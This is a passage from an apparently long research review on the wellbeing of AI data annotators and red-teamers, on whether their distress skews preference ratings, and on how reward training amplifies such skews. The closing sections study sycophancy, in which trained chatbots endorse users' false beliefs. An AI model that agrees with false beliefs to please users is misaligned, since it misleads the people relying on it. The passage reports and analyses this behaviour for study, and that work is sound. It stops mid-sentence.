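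Gillespie and colleagues also describe moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. A red-teamer who spends the day writing in the voice of a racist may feel guilty even though the purpose is to make a model safer.

### Three surveys by AI companies

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), contractors judged the output of language models at DeepMind. Each item was a prompt followed by a model's continuation of up to 100 tokens. The contractors marked whether the continuation was toxic, meaning rude or hateful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. After the first 100 items, and then about every 2 hours and 45 minutes, they answered a question about whether the task harmed their wellbeing more than similar work without negative language.

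The researchers published each person's worst answer, which was "much more" for 30.2% of people, "a bit more" for 32.1%, "the same" for 26.4% and "less" for 11.3%. They don't report how many people answered, but the percentages match 53 people, divided into 16, 17, 14 and 6.

The following year, some of the same researchers asked a similar question in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). They had crowdworkers in the United Kingdom try to make a chatbot called Sparrow break particular rules, such as a ban on threats. A survey followed each task about a rule on harm, and this time people could also answer that they didn't think they had seen any harmful language.

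Of the 120 people in two pilots, 106 chose that answer, seven said the task affected them about as much as similar work, and seven said it affected them less. Nobody reported a worse effect. In the full project, attackers reported a worse effect in 12 of 533 surveys. Another 209 people read finished conversations and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and 13 of them reported a worse effect.

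*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the Anthropic project, in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States attacked the company's models. According to the paper, the attackers enjoyed the work, but the only ratings of feelings it publishes come from 15 freelancers who reviewed transcripts of the attacks. The reviewers rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). They felt much more attentive (1.73 on average) and active (1.33) than upset (0.31), afraid (0.24) or ashamed (0.24).

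| | Welbl and colleagues | Glaese and colleagues | Ganguli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Short continuations, some chosen because they were probably toxic | Conversations with a chatbot | Transcripts of attacks on a chatbot |
| Responses | Repeated surveys, apparently of 53 people | 533 surveys of attackers, 209 of readers | 49 from 15 reviewers |
| Question | Effect compared with similar work | Effect compared with similar work | Strength of ten feelings |
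| Main result | 62.3% reported a worse effect at least once | 2.3% of attackers' surveys and 6.2% of readers' reported a worse effect | "Upset" averaged 0.31 out of 4 |

### Why the results differ

Welbl and colleagues counted everyone who reported a worse effect in at least one survey. If annotators had a 15% chance of reporting one each time, $1 - 0.85^6$, or 62%, would have done so at least once after six surveys. The researchers don't say how many surveys people usually completed, and real answers would be less independent than this calculation assumes, because someone upset on Monday is more likely to be upset on Tuesday. Still, the share of annotators who felt worse at any one time was probably well below 62%.

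Glaese and colleagues counted every survey, presumably including those from people who had seen nothing harmful. Only 14 of the 120 people in the pilots thought they had seen any harmful language. If the proportion was the same in the full project, roughly 60 of the attackers' 533 surveys came from people who had seen some, and the 12 bad reports would be about a fifth of those, close to the 15% in the previous example. Both calculations depend on guesses about numbers the papers leave out, so they don't prove that the two groups were equally affected. But most of the gap between 62% and 2% could come from differences in counting.

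The two groups read different things. Welbl and colleagues deliberately included text that software had scored as toxic, though they limited it to 30% of the total. Glaese and colleagues' attackers often failed to get anything offensive out of the chatbot, Sparrow, which after training broke the rule under attack only 8% of the time. Some of the rules listed under harm also had nothing to do with offensive language, such as the rule against Sparrow claiming to have feelings or opinions.

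Glaese and colleagues were surprised that their results differed from the earlier ones. They suggest that mixing rules about harm with other rules and letting people skip tasks may have helped, but they didn't test either idea.

People who read finished conversations reported a worse effect nearly three times as often as attackers did. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if every response came from a different person, but some attackers may have filled in several surveys. One possible reason for the gap is that attackers steered their own conversations, while readers had to read what someone else had written before deciding whether to skip it. Two readers mentioned skipping a sexual conversation that made them uncomfortable, and another found one about suicide hard to read.

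The attackers had different complaints. One wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said," which sounds more like mild moral injury than trauma. Asking people how reading harmful language affected them might not reveal this.

DeepMind asked respondents in both surveys to compare the task with similar work, so "a bit more" is hard to interpret. It could mean a moment of irritation or a bad night's sleep. It is stranger that seven of the 14 people in the Sparrow pilots who thought they had seen harmful language answered "less", as did about six of Welbl and colleagues' annotators. They may have found insults more interesting than ordinary labelling, or they may have read "less" as "not much".

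Ganguli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about feelings directly, but their averages don't show how the feelings were distributed. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses is a total of about 15 points. That total could come from 15 responses of slight upset or, much more worryingly, from four of strong upset and 45 of none.

The reviewers also had reasons to sound cheerful. They earned at least $20 an hour, and they received the survey in the same chat channel where they got instructions and talked with the researchers. One wrote, "Happy to do more of these." The comment may well have been sincere, but someone who wanted more work would also say that.

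Surveys can miss the people the work affects most, because those people may quit before they are surveyed. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators find a task upsetting, and 20 of those quit in the first week. In a survey the next week, 10 of the remaining 80 would be upset, so the rate would have fallen from 30% to 12.5% even though nobody felt better. Some of Welbl and colleagues' annotators opted out, and any who did so before completing 100 items would have missed the first survey. At Anthropic, about 50 of the attackers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so most of that dataset comes from people who were willing to continue.

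None of the three projects reports using a clinical questionnaire for trauma or asking people how they felt months later. Gillespie and colleagues note that moderators' problems can last long after the work ends.

### Sama's workers in Kenya

The best-known account of harm from reading text is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing company Sama, which had about three dozen people in Kenya label them. The labels helped train a filter for ChatGPT. One team read descriptions of sexual abuse, another hate speech, and a third descriptions of violence.

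All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read about. Four people are too few to show how common such reactions were, and those who suffered most may have been the most willing to talk. But if their accounts are accurate, the work seriously affected at least one in nine team members.

Sama disputed several of the workers' claims:

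| | Workers' accounts | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | 1.32 to 2 dollars, according to interviews and documents | 1.46 to 3.74 dollars |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The dispute over workload matters because someone labelling 70 passages would have almost eight minutes for each, while someone labelling 250 would have just over two. Some passages had well over 1,000 words, which would take most people about four minutes to read. Workers labelling 250 would have to rush through the longest passages or make up the time on shorter ones, with little chance to recover between them.

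OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. But workers who refused may have lost pay. According to the workers, junior labellers earned a basic salary of about 170 dollars a month, plus a bonus of about 70 dollars because the content was explicit. If leaving the project meant losing the bonus, it would have cut their fixed pay by 29%.

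Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. Perrigo attributes this to the traumatic nature of the work. OpenAI had also asked Sama to collect violent and sexual images, and Sama said it ended the contracts because the instructions for this came to include illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse. The early end is therefore weak evidence of how the text alone affected people. Some workers were unhappy to lose the project because the money supported their families.

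TIME later profiled Richard Mathenge, another Sama labeller, who said, "We were dealing with serious trauma." He and his colleagues had read such text for months.

These accounts are compatible with the company surveys because the jobs were so different. Welbl and colleagues' annotators read continuations of up to 100 tokens, and software had scored at least 70% of the continuations as probably harmless. The annotators chose their own hours and could switch to other work. Sama's workers spent all day reading passages about abuse and violence, often hundreds of words long. Much of this text appeared to come from the internet, so the case is better evidence about labelling harmful text in general than about rating model-written text.

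Journalists continue to report similar conditions. Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) describes workers, many in poorer countries, who review graphic material for 8 to 12 hours a day without adequate breaks or mental health support. It groups AI trainers with social media moderators, and text with images and video, so it's hard to tell which jobs cause the most harm. The contractor Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about disturbing topics in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

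### What studies of moderators can tell us about text

Clinical researchers have studied social media moderators more than they have studied annotators. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide whether a post breaks the rules, and may do this thousands of times in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. In that study, daily exposure to distressing material was associated with more psychological distress and secondary trauma, but not with lower general wellbeing.

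The last result is a reason for caution about surveys like DeepMind's, which asked about general wellbeing. Someone may have intrusive memories of what they saw at work and still be fairly satisfied with life, so a question about wellbeing alone could miss these symptoms.

The link between daily exposure and distress may overstate or understate the harm the content causes. Moderators who see the worst material every day may also have the worst shifts or managers, which would make the content look more harmful than it is. But moderators who cope badly may leave or ask for other work, so those still exposed daily would mostly be people who can tolerate the material, which would make it look less harmful than it is.

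*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which moderators reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), including unwanted memories of the content and avoidance of reminders of it. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a single patient in Barcelona who developed PTSD after working as a moderator. This case shows that doctors do make the diagnosis in moderators, but one case is not enough to estimate how many would receive it.

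Most of this evidence involves images and video, but people can develop secondary trauma without seeing disturbing images. The study of coping styles cites a review that found high rates of it among legal professionals whose clients had been through trauma. Lawyers learn about much of that trauma from conversations and documents. One of Sama's workers described a text's effect in visual terms, saying that by Friday he was disturbed from "thinking through that picture".

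Text may be easier to bear than photographs, because a photograph shows everything at once, while readers have to imagine a scene and can keep some distance by skimming. Annotators are less free to skim than ordinary readers, because they may need to read closely to choose the right label. One Sama worker had to decide how to classify a sexual story in which a character's consent changed partway through, which required more than skimming.

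Text from a model may also be less upsetting than a lawyer's file on what a client suffered, because the people in the model's text aren't real. This might not help much when the text resembles something that happened to the reader. It also wouldn't protect red-teamers from moral injury, since their own messages are real.

No study described here compares these situations directly. Researchers could present the same mildly upsetting events to one group as text and to another as images, tell half of each group that a machine had invented the events, and ask everyone about intrusive memories a week later. The results would apply only to mild content, because it would be hard to justify showing volunteers the kind of material that Sama's workers read.

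Until there is such evidence, the studies of moderators give good reason to expect that some people who label graphic text full-time will develop symptoms of trauma. But they are a poor basis for estimating how many will, or for judging the distress of annotators who come across an insult once an hour.

### Pay, deadlines and secrecy

Annotation can also be stressful for reasons unrelated to what people read. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, drew on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). It found that 86% of those surveyed worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and that a quarter relied on public assistance.

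The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. But 26% spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of those surveyed said they were paid when no tasks were available. For someone with the median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce effective pay to about $11.80 an hour.

Many of these workers have an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who do said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't had enough training for. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and in the United States, not having it can make it difficult to see a therapist.

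A union that wants to organise these workers helped run the survey, and people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The figures may therefore exaggerate how common bad conditions are. They also cover data workers in general, including people who rarely see anything upsetting.

Monitoring adds to the pressure. Sama's labellers could earn extra for speed and accuracy, so the company had to track both. Koebler describes Kenyan workers who answer mostly to algorithms they don't understand. Gillespie and colleagues point out that even checks on workers' mental health can feel like surveillance. People who fear losing their jobs may hide their distress, and employers may prefer not to ask, because a record of serious harm could make them legally liable. Gillespie and colleagues also criticise the organisers of a public red-teaming event for concluding that it was safe because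 nobody had used the therapists on call. People may avoid therapists because of stigma or because they don't realise they need help.

Many annotators sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to talk about their work. Some moderators also avoid the subject at home to spare their families. This silence could do harm because, according to Gillespie et al., support from colleagues, friends and family is one of the most effective protections. Secrecy also makes the problem harder to study. Perrigo's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

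It's difficult to separate the effects of the text from the effects of working conditions, because Sama's workers had graphic material, low pay and demanding targets all at once. A study could compare people who label harmful text with people who label harmless data for the same company, with the same wages and targets. If only the first group had intrusive memories, the text would be the likely cause. If both groups were exhausted, the working conditions would be a better explanation. The distinction matters because shorter exposure to the text would do little for an annotator who is distressed mainly by low pay.

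Measuring how distressed annotators are does not show whether distress changes their ratings. Annotators could still be accurate when distressed, and could be careless for other reasons.

### Legal claims

AFP reports that moderators who worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, have taken legal action in countries including Spain, Kenya and Ghana over their working conditions and alleged psychological harm. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya followed an investigation by Perrigo. Koebler writes that Sama has also faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and PTSD among its workers.

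Some of these claims draw on the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Gillespie and colleagues explain that the manual recognises repeated exposure to traumatic material at work as a possible basis for PTSD, so a moderator doesn't need to have been present at a violent event to qualify.

The Meta cases concern social media posts, so they don't settle what an AI company might owe someone who labelled text. That person would probably have to show that the text, rather than low pay, long shifts or something outside work, caused their illness. Doctors can usually diagnose PTSD more easily than they can establish its cause. The number of lawsuits isn't a good measure of harm, because non-disclosure agreements and legal costs may discourage people with serious injuries from suing, while publicity may encourage others to join a case.

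In May 2023, Mathenge, who had labelled text for Sama, was one of 150 African workers who voted to form a union for content moderators, according to TIME. Two months later, he and three former colleagues from the ChatGPT project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate how technology companies outsource this work and pass laws to protect the people who do it.

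## Does distress change the ratings themselves?

Nobody seems to have tested whether distress changes preference judgements of machine-generated text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the fullest argument that it does, but the paper includes no measurements of annotators, only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.

### What strain might do to a verdict

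Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father died last week and she can't sleep. One response assures her for a paragraph that everything she feels is natural before mentioning anything practical. Another offers brief condolences, then suggests ways to rest and people to call. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators under sustained strain come to favour the first kind of response, which validates feelings immediately and unconditionally, echoes the user's emotion and delays advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity".

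The term "rater state shift" refers to a systematic and lasting change in an annotator's mood, attention or self-control, caused by working conditions and wider pressures. It becomes a "rater state confound" when the recorded label reflects that state instead of a stable judgement of the responses. An annotator could be miserable for months, which would be a shift, without changing a single label. If many annotators' labels change in the same direction, the result is a systematic error.

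The argument draws on two ideas from psychology. People use their current feelings as information when they evaluate something, and attachment theory holds that distressed people seek closeness and comfort, so they may value text that provides them. The second idea supports the argument less well, because annotators are choosing a response for somebody else. Distress can also leave people numb or keen to avoid emotion, and they might then prefer the brisker response, so the direction of any effect on ratings is uncertain.

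### Two routes from distress to a label

Distress could come from the preference task itself when prompts concern suicide, abuse or violence. It could also carry over from other work, for example when someone labels harmful text for a filter one week and compares chatbot responses the next.

Direct exposure should change verdicts within a session as distressing prompts accumulate. If the software shuffles the prompts, some annotators will judge a given pair just after ten distressing prompts and others after none. Comparing their verdicts on that pair would be a fair test, because chance alone determines which group each annotator is in.

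If distress carries over between tasks, an annotator's ratings today should depend on last week's assignments, even if today's batch contains only recipes and spreadsheets. Researchers need a record of who did which task and when to detect this. Public datasets often include timestamps, but they seldom include what an annotator read before, and many don't identify annotators at all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that public evidence doesn't even establish that the same people do both jobs.

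They say their hypothesis would lose support if ratings stayed stable over time after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. A shift in ratings would be harder to interpret, because tiredness, practice and drift also change ratings over time.

### Five predictions and their rivals

| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| The more distressing content annotators have read in total, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Private records of each annotator's ratings and exposure |
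| Models show the validating pattern most when users describe trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions | Public models |
| Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma | Public models, plus knowledge of the annotators' conditions |
| On distressing prompts, affected models validate much more than they redirect users to advice or help | The same |
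| On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a standard refusal | The same |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mark only the first prediction as untestable from outside. But companies publish little about their annotators' working conditions, so in practice testing the last three also requires private information.

The second prediction can be tested today, but the test can't distinguish the effects of annotators' distress from those of sensible choices about tone. It compares the hypothesis with a baseline in which training makes a model equally warmer on every topic. A developer who wanted sympathetic answers for bereaved people and plain answers about tax forms would produce the predicted pattern even if no annotators were distressed.

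The proposed pilot has a similar limit. It would compare three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3, on 200 prompts, scoring features such as how early validation appears. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the ratings for the new comparisons in Tülu 3's preference training, so a positive result couldn't show that distressed people were the source, though it might show that GPT-4o passes on its own style. The researchers acknowledge this and present the pilot as a check on their measurements.

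A model might seem warm and validating for several other reasons. Its developer may have wanted an emotionally engaging product. A voice feature may make the same words more moving, or users may read feelings into the text. Hidden instructions and later training can also change a model's manner after annotators have finished. Many users found GPT-4o warmer than its successors, for example, but that fits the hypothesis and nearly all of these other explanations equally well.

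Ordinary taste could also explain the preference for the longer consolation. Rested annotators may share that preference, and the longer reply may in fact be better for some grieving users. Only a comparison between distressed and undistressed annotators could show how much distress adds to the preference.

### Mood as information

Psychologists have long studied whether people mistake their mood for a reaction to what they are judging. In one experiment in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail to induce a matching mood, then judged how satisfied they were with their lives. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a 2016 review, reports that even finding a coin in a copying machine influenced such judgements. It adds that a strong mood can crowd out other information.

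These findings apply more naturally to scores than to pairwise choices, because a gloomy annotator may mark both responses down. Distress can reverse a choice only if it changes the annotator's opinion of one response more than the other.

*Exposure to authoritarian values leads to lower positive affect, higher negative affect* is a rare paper that measures both people's mood and their ratings of a text they had just read. In pooled data from about 3,400 people, good mood correlated strongly with favourable ratings (0.56), and bad mood correlated weakly with them (−0.11). People reported their mood after reading, so a text they liked may have cheered them up, which would produce the same correlation.

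The texts promoted authoritarian values, egalitarian values or neither. Mood and type of text together explained 47% of the variation in ratings. Allowing the effect of mood to differ by type explained only about one percentage point more. Mood was therefore related to how much people liked a text, but had little to do with which type they liked. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis that distress changes which texts people prefer, although none of the texts offered comfort and the participants weren't traumatised.

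Research on disgust gives another reason to doubt the carryover route, which requires an emotion from one source to affect judgements of something unrelated. Researchers have often tested whether unrelated disgust makes moral judgements harsher. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) in which the effect was small and, after correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results), not significantly different from zero. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (2016), people who felt discomfort judged more harshly than those who felt disgust. A brief bad feeling doesn't reliably change people's moral judgements, though neither result rules out an effect of months of distress.

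### Seeing the same thing again

There is better evidence that repetition changes judgments. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, ran seven experiments with 3,301 people and found that they judged a misdeed less harshly if they had already read the same description. Repetition weakened their negative feelings. The effect disappeared when Effron told people to judge by reason rather than emotion.

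In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested whether repetition changes moral judgments in daily life. They texted headlines about corporate misconduct to 607 people in the United States over 15 days, then asked them to rate how unethical the conduct was in repeated and new headlines. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated repeated misdeeds 1.4 points less unethical than new ones, about half the effect found in similar laboratory experiments. The effect grew with each viewing, but by less each time. On the fitted curve, the rating for a headline seen 16 times was about 2.2 points lower than for one seen once.

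Annotators who label harmful text could become more lenient in the same way. But a two-point change would alter only verdicts that were already close. Annotators also mostly read different texts on similar themes, whereas these participants saw the same headlines repeatedly. Annotators may see far more of this material in total, and the study doesn't show what effect that would have.

Repetition can also make claims more believable, even to experienced professional moderators. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024), 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new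 ones, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines.

In a second experiment, some of the 239 moderators rated headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them, and this removed the illusory truth effect for false headlines. Warnings seem less useful, as *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) found no significant difference between experiments that warned people some statements might be false and those that didn't.

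This bias could matter when annotators judge facts, because a false claim that several models repeat may start to look familiar and therefore true. However, Lin and colleagues studied belief using headlines that weren't traumatic, so their results support the idea that exposure can lead to errors without causing distress.

### After reading hateful posts

Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, came closer to testing the effect of distressing text. In 2019, they had 2,622 people in Germany and the United States judge eight invented social media posts, many of them hateful. A random half answered questions about free speech before seeing the posts, and the rest afterwards. Support for letting people express deeply offensive opinions was about 8 percentage points lower among those who had already seen the posts. All such effects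 were small, less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

Participants also rated later posts as less hateful than the first one, yet were more willing to delete them. If annotators behave the same way, exposure could make them more lenient when they rate harm and stricter when they decide what to block. Someone rating a first post has nothing to compare it with, and may use the scale differently after seeing a worse one, so the lower ratings may not mean that people had become numb.

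Evidence about longer exposure is mixed. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a 2025 review, reports that bystanders who often encounter hateful content tend to become desensitised and to intervene less. But in Munzert and colleagues' study, participants who said they had witnessed or suffered online hate wanted about the same sanctions as other participants. People choose much of what they read online, so neither finding isolates the effect of exposure.

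Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, randomly assigned 30 young Polish adults to read either hateful comments about Arabs or comments on other social issues, then scanned their brains while showing them stories about people in pain. After the hateful comments, the stories produced less activity in a region associated with taking another person's perspective. Rated empathy for people in pain was also lower (3.23 vs. 3.55 out of 4), but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

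With only 15 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences in ratings of about one standard deviation or more, so the null result is weak evidence against a smaller effect. If hateful text does reduce empathy, annotators might care less about consoling responses. The rater's state would then confound the ratings, but in the opposite direction from the one Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict.

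Lasting differences between annotators could hide effects like these. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 crowdworkers each label 30 tweets for misogynistic hate speech. In the first half of the task, left-leaning workers agreed with experts on 70% of tweets, compared with 58% for centrists and 63% for right-leaning workers. The researchers didn't measure mood or earlier exposure.

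The study's closest measure to distress was neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood. Workers who scored higher on it labelled somewhat more tweets as hateful (a correlation of 0.25), but their agreement with experts was only slightly lower (−0.13). These are 2 of the study's 54 correlations, and a neuroticism score doesn't show whether a worker was distressed while labelling.

### An experiment that could settle it

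A direct test would randomly assign experienced annotators to label either distressing or neutral text for the same length of time, with equal pay and equally difficult instructions. Both groups would then judge 20 emotional and 20 neutral comparisons. In each pair, one response would validate the user's feelings or efforts at length before helping, and the other would help sooner. The two would match in accuracy and overall length, and the software would randomise their positions.

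Three patterns of results would have different meanings:

| Change after distressing text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More choices of the validating response on emotional pairs only | The proposed rater state confound |
| More choices of it on both kinds of pair | A general liking for warmth |
| Choices closer to 50–50 on both | Less careful judgement |

A reasonable target is a rise from 50% to 55% in how often annotators choose the validating response on emotional pairs. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,560 independent judgements per group. But one person's 20 judgements aren't independent, because the same tastes influence all of them. Survey researchers multiply the sample by a "design effect" to allow for this:

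$$D = 1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two judgements by the same person. With 20 judgements per person and a guessed correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 2.9, so each group would need about 4,500 judgements, or roughly 230 people. Showing that the rise is 5 points larger on emotional pairs than on neutral ones could require up to twice as many people, about 900 in total. If the true effect were only 3 points, these numbers would nearly triple.

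Drawing each person's pairs from a pool of several hundred would keep a few unusual texts from determining the result. A round of comparisons before the exposure would let researchers adjust for lasting differences in taste and use a smaller sample. They should also measure distress after the labelling, since a null result would mean little if the text hadn't caused any distress. Annotators who stop early should still do the comparisons if they are willing, since the text may have affected them most.

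One session could show only a short-lived effect, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with lasting strain. A company that already employs people to label graphic text could study this by randomising the order in which they rotate between harmful and neutral work, and giving everyone the same comparisons at the end of each month. Nobody would read more distressing text than the job already required, and comparisons several days after each rotation would show whether any effect lasts.

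## What happens to a model trained on skewed ratings, and can training correct for them?

A small bias in preference judgements can become a large one in the model trained on them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so even a slightly higher score is enough to favour one kind of response over another.

### From a few labels to a different model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worked through the arithmetic for their hypothesis about distressed annotators, but it applies to any bias that pushes judgements in one direction. Suppose annotators compare two equally good responses, one of which uses a list. Rested annotators choose each response half the time. A fifth of the labels come from tired annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the list. If $f$ is the fraction of labels affected, $d$ is the shift in those labels and $p_0$ is the preference without any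 bias, the average preference is

$$\bar{p} = (1 - f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + d) = p_0 + fd$$

With $f = 0.20$ and $d = 0.15$, the preference for the list rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

The reward model then turns this preference into a difference between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with $b = 1$, a preference $p$ corresponds to a difference of $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 0 when $p = 0.50$ and about 0.12 when $p = 0.53$. The response with the list therefore gains about 0.12 points.

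In the last stage, developers usually penalise the chatbot for departing too far from the model it started as, because otherwise it may produce strange text that happens to score well. If $\lambda$ is the strength of this penalty, ideal training gives each response $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is its probability before training and $r$ is its score. An extra 0.12 points multiplies the odds of the list by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A chatbot that used to write the two responses equally often would now write the list 77% of the time, although annotators chose it only 53% of the time.

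The strength of the penalty makes a big difference. With $\lambda = 1$, the chatbot would write the list 53% of the time, the same rate as the annotators, but with $\lambda = 0.05$, it would do so 92% of the time. The starting preference matters too. A shift from 0.80 to 0.83 adds 0.20 points instead of 0.12, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it multiplies the odds by about 7.

These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured $f$ or $d$ for tired or distressed annotators. The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits one pair of responses perfectly. A real reward model has to fit thousands of pairs, and it can apply a bias to new responses only if the favoured responses share a feature it can detect. Lists and length are easy to detect, but a bias would be harder to learn if tired annotators favoured different kinds of response in different sessions.

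### When annotators make the same mistakes

Annotators who work for the same contractor share instructions, managers and shifts, so their errors may be correlated. The design effect from the previous section, $1 + (n - 1)\rho$, also applies to groups of people, where $n$ is the number of annotators in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two members' judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with one judgement each and $\rho = 0.1$. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators provide as much information as about 48 independent ones (1,000/20.9). The 0.1 is another guess, since nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbots.

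If each of the 1,000 annotators has a 53% chance of choosing the list, the expected number of votes for it is 530, whether or not their errors are correlated. But correlation makes the actual count likely to be further from 530. The typical error is about 1.6 percentage points for independent annotators and 7.2 points for these groups.

The lost precision makes a 3-point bias almost impossible to detect. The dataset may also lean several more points in either direction by chance, and the reward model learns that lean too. Hiring more people for the same five groups barely helps, since 2,000 annotators in groups of 400 provide only about as much precision as 49 independent ones. Recruiting from more contractors would help much more, if their annotators work under different conditions.

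### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

$$\text{agreement after} - \text{agreement before} = \frac{\text{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right]}$$

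The covariance (Cov) and the average ($\mathbb{E}$) are over responses from the starting model. The denominator is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when agreement is positively correlated with $e^{r/\lambda}$.

If training is light (large $\lambda$), this reduces to a simple condition: agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Under heavier training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.5. Agreeing responses then average −0.04, and with $\lambda = 1$ training makes agreement slightly less common. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of agreement rise about fifteenfold, because training strongly favors the agreeing responses that score 0.5.

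The effect also depends on the starting model. If agreement has a constant advantage of 0.12 points and $\lambda = 0.1$, a model that agreed with a false belief 10% of the time before training would agree 27% of the time afterwards. A model that never agreed before training would still never agree. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification where the starting model is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes.

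They trace the score advantage back to annotators. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing responses score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of annotators preferring agreement to correction are positive. An agreeing response can win most comparisons and still fail this condition. Suppose one beats each of nine clumsy corrections 60% of the time but loses to one excellent correction 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would make agreement less common.

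Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions, then generated 64 responses to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers also had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

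These results support the account of how training amplifies a skewed reward, but they are weaker evidence that annotators caused the skew. A reward model may score a false answer highly because it hasn't learned the relevant fact, even if every annotator who compared similar answers chose correctly.

Annotators could also teach a model sycophancy without preferring sycophantic answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when annotators reward agreement with correct claims, the model may learn a broader association between agreeing and being rewarded. They suggest checking the data by type of claim and reweighting it before training, so that cases calling for correction don't mostly reward agreement.

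In another experiment, the same researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards from an LLM judge. Some of the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and others played them down. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions. The skewed reward's effect was far smaller than the threefold change in odds in the example with lists.

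Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

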